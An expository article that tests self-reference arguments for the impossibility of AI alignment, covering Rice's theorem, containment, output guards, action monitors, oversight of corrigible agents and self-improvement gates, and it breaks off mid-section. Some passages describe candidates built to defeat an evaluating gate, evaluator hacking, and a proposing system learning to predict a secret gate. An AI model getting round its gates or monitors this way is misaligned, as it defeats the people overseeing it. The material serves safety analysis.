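# Self-reference arguments that AI alignment is impossible: which are proofs and which dissolve

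## What is a self-reference argument, and what must it assume to prove an impossibility?

AI alignment is the task of building artificial intelligence systems that reliably do what the people responsible for them intend. One family of objections holds that this is impossible with any amount of skill or computing power, because it eventually requires applying an AI system, a proof or an overseer to itself. These objections claim that no program can certify every AI, since an AI could contain a copy of the certifier and act against its verdict. They also claim that no agent can prove its own reasoning sound, that no forecaster can predict people who react to the forecast, and that every overseer needs an overseer. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), for example, argues that delegating control of an advanced AI to further AIs moves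 the gap in certification elsewhere and "never closes it".

These objections borrow their form from some of the best-known results in logic. The oldest related example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. Scholars often credit its discovery to Eubulides in the 4th century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008). In 1891 Georg Cantor used similar reasoning to prove that some infinite collections are larger than others. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Alan Turing used it to prove limits on what formal theories can prove, what languages can define and what programs can decide. Those theorems are secure, but self-reference alone proves nothing, so an impossibility argument about AI needs something more. For example, "This sentence contains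 four words" refers to itself and is simply false.

Self-reference comes up more in AI than in most engineering. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a person playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can hold all of it in mind, with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The embedded agent is smaller than its world, is made of the same kind of parts, and can reason about and change itself, so questions about its own behaviour arise whether or not a designer wants them.

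### The contrary device

Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given the prediction "red". Anyone who can program a function with two possible inputs and two possible outputs can build one.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the situation to an equation. A predictor must write down a prediction P, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time before the device takes its action A, also 0 or 1. The prediction is correct if P = A. If the device receives P and always does the opposite, then A = not-P, so a correct prediction would have to satisfy P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 does.

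Neither more knowledge nor more computing power helps the predictor. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a predictor that finds no solution and writes 0 by default. The device will then output 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can work this out in advance. But the predictor can't use this knowledge, because writing 1 would make the device output 0. Ismael gives the predictor unlimited time and computing power, and it still cannot correctly predict the output of a device that takes the prediction as its input.

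This rules out only a predictor that always gives the device its prediction and is always correct. An outside observer who keeps the prediction private can be right every time. In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven presented a version of the puzzle as an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. Rummens and Cuypers reject that reading because a simple machine does the same thing, and its behaviour is fully determined throughout.

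The puzzle has the form of a *diagonal argument*, which proves that something cannot exist by constructing a case that obtains that thing's verdict and does the opposite. The thing supposed to give the verdicts, whether a predictor, a test or a safety check, is the *judge*. The *flip* is the step that turns each possible verdict into a different one, here by swapping 0 and 1.

### How a program obtains its own code

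A person gives the box predictions about itself. A program that queries a predictor without help has to specify which program the query is about, so it needs its own source code. It can't get that code just by quoting its full text, because a program that contained such a quotation would be longer than its own text.

A program is a piece of text, and any text can be read as a whole number, so programs can take programs as inputs, including themselves. We write run(n, x) for the output of program number n on input x. Some programs never halt on some inputs, and then run(n, x) has no value. A function is *total computable* if some program computes it and halts with an answer on every input.

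The key result is the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For every total computable function h that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like h(e): run(e, x) = run(h(e), x) for every x, where two computations that both run forever count as equal. Yanofsky gives a short proof in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*. In this notation, it goes as follows.

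1. For each number m, let s(m) be the program that, on input x, first computes k = run(m, m), then applies h to k, and then runs program h(k) on x.
2. Producing the text of s(m) from m is a mechanical job that always finishes, even if the program s(m) itself would run forever. So s is total computable, and some program c computes it: run(c, m) = s(m).
3. Let e = s(c). By step 1, program e behaves like program h(run(c, c)). But run(c, c) = s(c) = e, so e behaves like h(e).

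Let h(y) be the program that prints the number y whatever its input. The theorem then gives a program that prints its own code, called a *quine*. If h(y) is instead the program that queries a predictor about program y and does the opposite of what is predicted, the theorem gives the contrary device as software that needs no input from anyone. In general, a programmer may write "let e be my own code" as a line in any program.

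*The gate of self-address* (2026) points out that the recursion theorem concerns program codes and does not require h to treat two programs alike when they behave alike. The construction therefore also works against an AI certifier that reads source code, which might well approve one program and reject another with identical behaviour.

A similar device for sentences, the *diagonal lemma*, works in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Logicians give every formula a number, so that statements about numbers can stand in for statements about formulas. By the lemma, for every formula E(x) with one blank there is a sentence C such that PA proves C ↔ E(⌜C⌝), where ⌜C⌝ is the number of C. So C is provably equivalent to the claim that C has the property E.

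The construction mirrors Kleene's. Let D be the function that takes the number of a formula B(x), puts that number into B's blank, and returns the number of the resulting sentence. Let G(x) be the formula E(D(x)), and let C be G(⌜G(x)⌝), which is G with its own number in its blank. Then C is E(D(⌜G(x)⌝)). Since D(⌜G(x)⌝) is by definition the number of C, C is equivalent to E(⌜C⌝). *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) stresses that this is a finite substitution procedure with no circular definition. If E is "x is the number of an unprovable sentence", then C is the sentence behind Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

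### One theorem behind the family

Cantor's, Tarski's and Turing's arguments look alike, and a theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere explains why. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere 2006, a reprint of a 1969 paper) states the theorem in terms of category theory, but a version with plain sets is enough here.

Let A and Y be sets, which can be thought of as the cases and the possible answers. Suppose that f assigns to each a in A a function f(a) from A to Y, and that every function from A to Y equals f(a) for some a in A. Then every function t from Y to Y has a *fixed point*, a value y with t(y) = y.

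To prove this, take any t and define a function g from A to Y by g(a) = t(f(a)(a)). Since f reaches every function from A to Y, g = f(b) for some b. Then g(b) = t(f(b)(b)) = t(g(b)), so g(b) is a fixed point of t.

*Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) presents f as a grid. Each a has a row listing the values of f(a), and the entries f(a)(a) run down the diagonal. Applying t to every diagonal entry gives a new row, g. If t always changes its input, then for every a, g differs from the row of a in column a, so g is not a row of the grid. The diagonal is the most convenient path, but Yanofsky shows that any scheme works as long as it changes at least one entry in each row.

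Read backwards, the theorem is a machine for impossibility proofs. If some t has no fixed point, then no f reaches every function.

- **Cantor.** Take A to be the natural numbers, Y to be {0, 1} and t to be the swap; then no list contains every set of numbers, because the set of those n that are not in the n-th set is missing.
- **The liar.** Take A to be the formulas with one blank, and f(a)(b) to be the truth value of a when it is applied to b; if the language could define its own truth, "is not true of itself" would be one of the formulas, and it would be true of itself exactly if it were not.
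- **Halting.** Suppose that a total computable test settled whether program a halts on input b; then some program would run the test on (a, a) and do the opposite, and given its own code it would halt exactly if it did not.

In each case the contradiction refutes an assumption that something exists. Yanofsky compares this to the old puzzle of a village whose barber shaves exactly those who do not shave themselves. No such village exists, and few people find that troubling.

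### The premises

The calculation is the same every time and is not in dispute. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, separates it from what he calls the representation hypothesis, the assumption that f reaches the functions in question. Nearly all the difficulty in applying the theorem is in showing that this assumption holds. Yanofsky notes that the proof needs less than the theorem assumes, because f only has to reach the one function g. So anyone arguing against an alignment scheme this way has to show that the contrary case they rely on can exist in the setting they describe. A diagonal argument about judges and verdicts has four premises.

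1. *Self-representation.* The system can represent itself well enough that someone can build, inside it, a case that obtains the judge's verdict on that very case and acts on it.
2. *A flip without a fixed point.* Every available verdict leads to a different one.
3. *Definite answers.* The judge must return one of the available verdicts every time.
4. *Full coverage.* The judge must be right about all cases, contrary ones included.

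The red and green box satisfies all of these assumptions. Cutting the wire that carries the prediction to the box removes the first assumption, and so removes the contradiction.

### The exits

The contradiction needs all four premises, so giving up any one of them avoids it. Each choice has a drawback, and whether a real alignment scheme can work despite that drawback is usually the more interesting question.

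**Enlarging the set of answers** can make the second premise false. Suppose the predictor may announce a probability p that the box flashes green, and the box then flashes green with probability 1−p. A correct announcement must satisfy p = 1−p, so the only correct announcement is p = 1/2. The flip therefore has a fixed point when extended to probabilities, although it had none on {0, 1}. However, a prediction of 1/2 gives no information about which light will come on.

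Allowing more answers does not always remove the contradiction. One response to the liar adds a third value, "meaningless", for sentences that are neither true nor false. Yanofsky gives the standard reply, the strong liar, a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself false or meaningless. The new flip sends "true" to "false" and both "false" and "meaningless" to "true", so it has no fixed point either. Allowing probabilities can fail in the same way. If a box flashes green for certain when p is at most 1/2, and red for certain when p is above 1/2, every announcement is wrong. The first box avoids this because its response is continuous. Any continuous function t from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself has a fixed point, because t(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so it equals zero somewhere in the interval. A box whose response jumps requires a further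 change, such as allowing random answers at exactly the point of the jump, as reflective oracles (idealised question-answerers for programs) do.

**Allowing no answer** drops the third premise. A judge can run any program it receives and report "halts" if that program halts. Its reports are always correct, but it gives no answer for programs that run forever. A contrary program that waits for this judge's report waits forever, so it never halts, and the judge has made no false report about it. The recursion theorem also depends on allowing programs to give no answer. Let h turn each program into one that runs it and adds one to the result. The theorem then supplies a program e for which run(e, x) = run(e, x) + 1. This equation can hold because e never produces a number, which leaves both sides undefined.

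**Restricting the cases** drops the fourth premise. The contrary box can't defeat a predictor that only has to handle devices that never receive its predictions. For any one program on any one input, either the program that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "never halts" gives the right answer, though nobody may know which. Turing's theorem shows that no single program can give the right answer for all programs, and Rice's theorem extends this from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. An engineer who can choose which program to build doesn't have to judge arbitrary ones.

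**Weakening what counts as correct** keeps the same cases but lowers the standard the judge must meet in each. A check is *sound* if it never approves a bad case and *complete* if it never rejects a good one. Diagonal arguments often rule out only a check that is both. A sound check can reject the contrary case and anything else it cannot settle, though it will then reject some good cases. (A check that rejects everything is also sound, so soundness alone is not very useful.) Another weakening requires only that the judge be right eventually. The judge can guess that a program will never halt, keep running it, and change the guess if it halts. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct for every program, including the contrary ones. Such functions are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program's successive guesses approach the correct values, but there is no way to know when they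 are close.

**Making the judge stronger than the judged** gives up self-representation. Rummens and Cuypers' outside observer is one example. Another is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI is uncomputable, and so more powerful than the environments it reasons about. No computable environment can contain AIXI and do the opposite of what it expects. But AIXI doesn't cover worlds that contain another AIXI, and an agent that has to deal with its equals can't avoid the self-reference argument this way.

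### Contradiction and regress

A *regress* is a chain in which each step seems to need another step of the same kind before it. People often confuse regress with self-reference, but the contrary device shows that they differ. Suppose the predictor foresees that the device will overturn its first prediction, and secretly makes a second. If the device receives that one too, the predictor needs a third, and so on. Earlier writers thought this exchange was central to the puzzle and concluded that whoever calculates faster wins. Rummens and Cuypers remove the regress by requiring the prediction at a fixed time before the action, and P = not-P still has no solution.

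A regress can also exist without any contradiction. In Zeno's paradox, Achilles runs ten times as fast as a tortoise that has a head start of, say, 100 metres. By the time he has covered the 100 metres, the tortoise is 10 metres further on, then 1 metre, and so on without end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument that he never catches up assumes that infinitely many positive quantities must have an infinite sum, which is false. The point where they meet is also a fixed point. When Achilles has run x metres, the tortoise is at 100 + x/10, so they meet where x = 100 + x/10, at about 111 metres. Achilles reaches that point even though nobody could finish listing the stages one by one.

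An endless chain may show only that one naive procedure never stops, or it may contain a real contradiction. The philosopher Stephen Yablo constructed an infinite sequence of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. No assignment of truth values to them is consistent, even though no sentence refers back to itself. We have to work out whether a regress is harmless from its content, because its length doesn't settle the question. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* claims that the question of who verifies the verifier is the same obstruction as the diagonal one. That is true only if each level in the chain of verifiers satisfies the four premises.

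### Four verdicts, and a caution about fixed points

An impossibility argument of this kind can turn out in four ways. It *stands* if its premises hold in the setting it is about, as they do for a predictor that must reveal a definite prediction to the contrary box. It *stands with a narrower reach than claimed* if it has a valid theorem but its conclusion goes beyond what the theorem proves. For example, it would be wrong to infer from the contrary box that nobody can predict the box, because an outside observer who keeps the prediction private can. The argument is *dissolved by a fixed point* if some answer remains correct after everything that reacts to it has reacted. Kleene's theorem dissolved the belief that no program could contain its own description in this way. Finally, an argument has *no theorem behind it* if it describes a loop or a chain but lacks the premises needed to derive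 a contradiction.

The third verdict is weaker than it sounds, because a fixed point may exist and still be of little use. It may not be unique. For example, "This sentence is true" can consistently be either true or false, and nothing in the sentence determines which. A fixed point may also be uncomputable. Some computable, continuous maps of a square to itself have no computable fixed point, although Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. Higuchi therefore distinguishes the existence of a fixed point, a uniform method that finds one for every map, and a least fixed point, which is a canonical choice among several.

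A fixed point also need not be good. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. It looks for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five yields more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the five, because it proves the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing". Proving this makes the agent take the five, and the second half is then true simply because the agent does not take the ten, since a conditional with a false condition is true. This reasoning is circular, but Löb's theorem, a result about what a theory can prove from its own proofs, turns it into an actual proof. The agent's conclusion is stable and logically correct, and more thinking will not change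 it, but the agent ends up with five dollars less than it could have had.

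## Can any program decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned?

No program can read the code of an arbitrary AI system and always report correctly whether the system is aligned. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and the proof is short and not in dispute. Several authors draw from it the much larger conclusion that nobody can align or contain an advanced AI.

### Rice's theorem, proved for harm

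According to Rice's theorem, no non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is decidable. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not, and *decidable* if some total computable test gives the right answer for every program. Whether a program ever does harm is a property of its behaviour, so two programs that behave alike either both have it or both lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's description. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* gives the example of "at most 100 states", which can be checked by counting.

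To prove this for harm, pick any harmful action, such as sending a patient's records to a stranger. Given a machine M and an input x, write a program H that works in two steps.

1. H runs M on x and takes no action in the meantime.
2. If that run ends, H performs the harmful action.

Running M on x is only calculation, so H does harm exactly when M halts on x. Writing H requires pasting M and x into a template, but not knowing whether M halts. A test that could tell harmful programs from harmless ones could therefore decide whether M halts on x for every M and x, which Turing proved no test can do. The same proof works for other non-trivial properties if, in step 2, H instead imitates a program that differs in that property from a program that does nothing.

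Rice stated his theorem for the results that programs return when they halt, but an AI agent could do harm without ever returning anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore restates the theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs. The same proof works because H performs no action while it waits for M.

A program can list all the harmful programs by running every program in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding each one when it does harm. But as Amer and colleagues note, no program can list all the safe ones. If one could, we could run both listing programs side by side until a given program appeared on one of the lists, which would tell us whether it was harmful.

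The underlying contrary case is an AI that runs the test on its own code and does harm if and only if the test approves it. Of the four premises of a diagonal argument, full coverage is the one to examine here.

### The argument against containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this proof to argue that humans could not safely confine a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. The paper defines containment as a procedure that takes a program R and its data D, determines whether running R on D would harm humans, and allows the run only if it would not. Its proof uses H under the name HaltHarm. Since no algorithm can predict harm for every R and D, the paper concludes that containment is incomputable.

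*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, points out that the theorem is about a procedure for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is much more pessimistic and holds that powerful AI systems cannot be contained, but it too notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs.

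This reply is right but incomplete, because Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated it. They assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a single program that can run any other program it receives as data. The assumption matters because if a program R behaves like whatever program it finds in its data, then no algorithm can decide which data make R harmful, even though R itself never changes. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that even a very capable AI would have little reason to run them, since the problems we want solved are not arbitrary.

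The assumption is also not enough, because an agent that can simulate every program need not act out every program it simulates. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is effectively a universal machine, but that person can work through any computation without hurting anyone when it ends. In HaltHarm, too, the simulated machine has no contact with the world, and all the harm comes from the line of code that runs after the simulation. The undecidability would apply to one fixed AI only if that AI carried out whatever program it was given, including any harmful actions. Amer and colleagues call a recipient of messages *instructable* if it does this exactly, with no limit on time or memory, and they prove that no algorithm can identify the messages that would lead such a recipient to do harm. But an AI that obeyed every instruction would be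 dangerous anyway, because it would obey harmful ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification, mathematical proof that software behaves as intended, because it works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. They expect that machines able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change will have to fall outside those classes. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering, and Rice's theorem doesn't support it. They also write that in the best case we must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. This needs qualifying, because a sound check errs only by rejecting harmless programs.

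### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but argue that developers can still build provably aligned systems. If each of a finite set of components provably has the desired property, and a finite set of operations provably preserves it, then every system built from them has the property too. There are infinitely many such systems, and a program can list them all. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture rather than try to impose it afterwards on an arbitrary model.

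An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), considers an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed amount of calculation on each input and so always halts. If its input is L bits long, a tester can try all 2^L inputs and check each output with a function J that approves or rejects outputs. This settles the question in principle but takes far too long for any realistic L. The paper's faster alternative is to run J on each output as the network produces it and substitute a harmless default whenever J rejects one. The combined system then always satisfies J.

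The guarantee can fail when the network runs in a loop, as with an AI agent that keeps acting until it decides it has finished. Such an agent might never halt, and J approves only single outputs. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter, or an equivalent mechanism, that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps.

Guaranteed halting alone does not make alignment decidable, though. Consider a program that, on input n, runs M for n steps, does harm if M has halted by then, and otherwise stops. This program halts on every input, but it is harmful on some input exactly when M halts, so no general test can decide whether programs of this kind are safe. This problem does not arise for the neural network, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, being able to decide alignment does not guarantee it, because a machine that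 always halts may still be misaligned. Their method also does not provide a J that captures what people want, and writing one is the hardest part.

### Agents that an attacker has rewritten

CSER's reply assumes that the designer chooses the program, but sometimes an adversary does. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) describes an agent with five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to humans first and the ordinary task last. The design is meant to make the agent *corrigible*, meaning that it shuts down on request, doesn't interfere with its off switch, and creates only agents that do the same. Nayebi proves bounds on how often the agent violates these requirements, and asks what an overseer could verify after an attacker has overwritten the objectives.

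An overseer that must handle arbitrary programs cannot always decide whether one will ever violate corrigibility. Given any program P, an attacker can build an agent that idles while P runs and violates corrigibility if P halts. Deciding whether every such agent will ever commit a violation would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Nayebi extends the result to overseers with *oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can decide. Logicians rank such questions in levels. Level one includes the halting problem, level two includes the halting problem for programs that may consult a level-one oracle, and so on. Nayebi proves that whether an arbitrary agent is aligned remains undecidable for an overseer with an oracle of any fixed level, and places current proposals for AI-assisted oversight, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human, at level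 one or below. But this result depends on letting the agents consult the same oracle as the overseer. If the agents were ordinary programs, an overseer with a halting oracle could decide whether one was aligned by using the oracle to determine whether a search for a violation would ever succeed.

The problem still has a "decidable island", the question of whether a violation occurs within a limited number of steps. Nayebi shows that a randomised check can answer this question in a time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. The check can also keep everything except the verdict private, so a company need not reveal its model's weights. Repeated trials can still miss a violation that is rare enough, and a check of the first thousand steps won't catch an agent that waits until step 1,001 to commit one.

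Nayebi disagrees with Melo and colleagues about what to do next. Melo and colleagues would restrict the systems people build. Nayebi thinks developers are unlikely to accept such restrictions, and prefers statistical guarantees together with incentives, detection and response.

### Filters on text and monitors on actions

Many deployed systems filter a model's outputs instead of evaluating the model itself. Amer and colleagues call the filter a *guard* and the set of forbidden outputs a *policy*. An *exact* guard blocks every forbidden output and no others. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

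An exact guard exists if and only if a program can decide which strings are forbidden. Such a program can itself serve as the guard. Conversely, given an exact guard, we can decide whether a string w is forbidden by trying prompts and random seeds until the model produces w, which must happen eventually, and then checking whether the guard blocks it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many strings, because a list of exceptions could correct finitely many errors and make the guard exact.

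A program can always decide whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no program can always decide whether a sentence of arithmetic is false or whether running a given piece of code would do harm. So no filter could satisfy a law that required it to block all harmful code and nothing else, at least if the model it filters can write any program.

However, the theorem is about how many strings a guard misjudges, and it gives no lower bound on how often the guard errs in use. Amer and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings covers, say, 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted strings in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. This proves only that such a guard exists. If the policy is undecidable,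 no single algorithm can construct one for every finite set of strings. A low average error also gives little protection against attackers, who choose their outputs. If attackers make a fraction α of requests, get a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ each time, then the expected loss per request is at least ασλ, however rarely the guard errs on average.

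A designer can sometimes enforce a policy without predicting what a program will do. Suppose the policy forbids certain named actions, such as deleting a file. No guard can always work out from a program's text whether it will ever delete a file. But a *monitor* that sees each action just before it happens can let the program run and stop it if the next action is a deletion. It prevents every deletion and never interrupts a program that was not about to delete something. Given the program H from the proof of Rice's theorem, the monitor lets it run and intervenes only if M halts.

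Amer and colleagues prove that this monitor is exact if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. The monitor works only if someone can name the harmful actions in advance. If the harm lies in what a message says, the monitor has to judge the message before it goes out, and it faces the same difficulty as guards. For AI agents that use tools, the proof is still a good reason to strictly control actions and rely less on judging in advance the text that requests them.

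### Safe systems without a proof of safety

A related argument concerns proofs rather than tests. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if a consistent theory includes enough arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs, then the theory can neither prove nor refute some sentences. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concludes from this that some AI systems are safe even though a given theory cannot prove it.

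No theory that proves only truths can prove the safety of every safe program. This follows from the asymmetry between harm and safety. If such a theory could, a program could list all the safe programs by working through every possible proof, but no program can list them all.

The recursion theorem lets us construct a safe program that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove safe. Let G be a program that searches for a proof in PA that G never does harm, and does harm if it finds one. If there were such a proof, G would find it and do harm, so PA would have proved something false. Assuming that PA proves only truths, there is no such proof, so G searches forever and never does harm. This argument is itself a proof that G is safe. It assumes that PA proves only truths, which PA cannot prove but stronger theories can. "Unprovable" here always means unprovable in a particular theory. G is also a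 program that nobody trying to build a safe AI would write. A developer needs only one useful system with a proof of safety, and the existence of other safe systems without proofs doesn't rule that out.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev 2025) claims to prove that for any policy on prompts, some adversarial prompts will get past its guardrails. The argument uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It concerns statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits", where n is a large fixed number. There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If a checker could verify it for one of them, a short program could search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted a proof for one of the prompts, and then print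 that prompt. Specifying n takes only about log n bits, so this program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified.

The reasoning is sound up to this point, but the unverifiable truth is about the lengths of programs that print x, not about whether the policy forbids x or a filter would catch it. A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, so Vassilev's proof applies to it, yet a one-line filter enforces it perfectly. The short program in the proof has to go through the forbidden prompts one at a time, so the proof assumes a way of recognising them. The proof therefore doesn't establish the claim about guardrails. Real guardrails do fail often, and Vassilev cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. The advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the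 rules is sensible whether or not Gödel's results apply.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues go further in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), claiming to prove that "perfect alignment of agentic AI systems is mathematically unattainable". Their 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that a sufficiently general AI will come across true statements that its formal framework cannot prove, will have to fall back on heuristics or outside data, and may then behave unpredictably. But an AI can do the right thing without settling every mathematical question it meets. For example, it could decline to act or choose an action that is safe whether the statement is true or false.

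They also construct an agent whose outputs settle down if a machine M halts and keep changing if it does not. So no algorithm can decide for every agent whether its outputs will settle down. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then extend this to "any LLM AI agent" and conclude that steering AI behaviour is impossible. Both steps are invalid. An agent that always gives the same answer settles down, and its designer has steered it completely. If the argument worked, it would also undermine their own proposal to let diverse and partly misaligned AIs keep one another in check, because that requires humans to steer some of the AIs. Their experiments don't support the claim either. In ten debates among language models, proprietary models with strong guardrails mostly kept their positions when a human tried to provoke them.

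### Testing after training, or building with a proof

The argument from Rice's theorem holds, but it proves less than its use against alignment suggests. It rules out a tool that judges every AI system correctly. Its consequences for a developer depend on where the system comes from.

Most developers train a system and test it afterwards. Training searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well, not one that is easy to analyse, so CSER's point about choosing the program applies less well to these developers than to a programmer who writes every line. The trained system is still one particular program, and the theorem gives no reason to think it can't be analysed. But developers can't have a test that is certain to give the right verdict on whatever training produces. They can use a sound test and keep training until something passes, at the risk that nothing useful ever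 does. Ordinary test suites are not sound, because they cover only some of the possible inputs and a system that passes them all can still misbehave on the rest.

A developer who builds a system together with a proof of its safety avoids the problem Rice's theorem describes. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. Finding the proof may be very hard, but the developer can choose a design that makes it easier and abandon designs for which they can't find one. Amer and colleagues give a verified operating-system kernel as an example of this approach. Whether it can produce anything as capable as a trained model is an open engineering question.

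A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, so the program may still cause a kind of harm that the specification leaves out. The proof covers only the program it was written for, so an AI that rewrites its own code needs a new proof after each change.

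## Can an automated check approve exactly the self-modifications that are improvements?

AI agents can already edit their own code, prompts and tools. In a typical self-improvement loop, the agent proposes a change and an automated *gate*, such as a test suite or a second AI model, accepts or rejects it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always halts can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

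In this model, the base agent p is the current program and the candidate q is a program that might replace it. The score J(p) measures how good p really is, and may be uncomputable. The gate V is a total computable function that returns V(p, q) = 1 to accept the replacement and 0 to reject it. The candidate is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). V is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

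### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

The proof uses a crude score J, where J(p) is 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if p outputs anything else or never halts. Let p be a program that outputs 0 on input 0, so J(p) = 0. The recursion theorem lets us write a candidate q that has access to its own code and works as follows.

1. q computes V(p, q).
2. If V accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects, q outputs 1.

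Since V always halts, q does too. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so V has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so V has rejected a real improvement. Every gate is therefore either unsound or incomplete.

The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some behaviours score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for the gate alone, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wiedermann with applying that theorem to self-improvement in 2012. The new proof adds an explicit candidate on which a given gate fails.

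Moser and colleagues see this candidate as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator without doing what the evaluator is supposed to check. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a sound gate rejects q, so nothing bad gets through and the only loss is a missed improvement. A person who sees the rejection could install q by hand and benefit from it, much as an outside observer can predict the red and green box. If a program automated that override, the gate and override together would be a new gate, which would fail on a different candidate.

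### Searching for one improvement

A developer may only need to find one improvement whenever the agent's proposals include one, rather than get a verdict on every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher S that takes the base agent p and the code of a program E that lists proposals. S must always halt and return either one of the proposals or "none". It is *sound* if any proposal it returns is an improvement, and *weakly complete* if it never returns "none" when the list contains an improvement.

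No searcher is both, because the list can depend on the searcher. By the recursion theorem, there is a program E whose first proposal is a candidate q and whose other proposals are all p, unchanged. The candidate q computes what S returns when given p and E, then outputs 0 if S returns q and 1 otherwise.

- If S returns q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement, so S is unsound.
- If S returns p, it is also unsound, because p is not better than itself.
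- If S returns "none", then q scores 1, so the list contained an improvement and S missed it.

Rice's theorem does not directly give this result, because it does not cover finding one example with the help of the code that generates the examples.

The argument depends on the requirement that S always halt. Without it, since p is known to score 0, a searcher could run all the proposals side by side and return the first one that outputs 1. It would find an improvement whenever there was one and otherwise run forever. If S worked this way on the list above, S would wait for q while q waited for S, so q would never output anything and the list would contain no improvement.

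### Coin flips, secrecy, memory and human reviewers

Real gates are often random, secret or changeable. Moser and colleagues show that none of these features restores the guarantee.

Suppose the gate flips coins and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 on every pair of programs. If it halts whatever the coins show, it has only finitely many possible runs on a given pair. An ordinary program can simulate them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if this is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which is impossible. Randomness does help reflective oracles, which may answer at random where no definite answer is consistent, but a gate with bounded error has to favour the right answer on every pair.

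Hiding the gate's code makes the contrary candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, so the gate cannot be right about every case. Secrecy can still be a useful defence against a particular attacker. It weakens over time if the system proposing modifications sees which ones the gate accepts, or reads the reviewer's comments, because it can learn to predict the gate.

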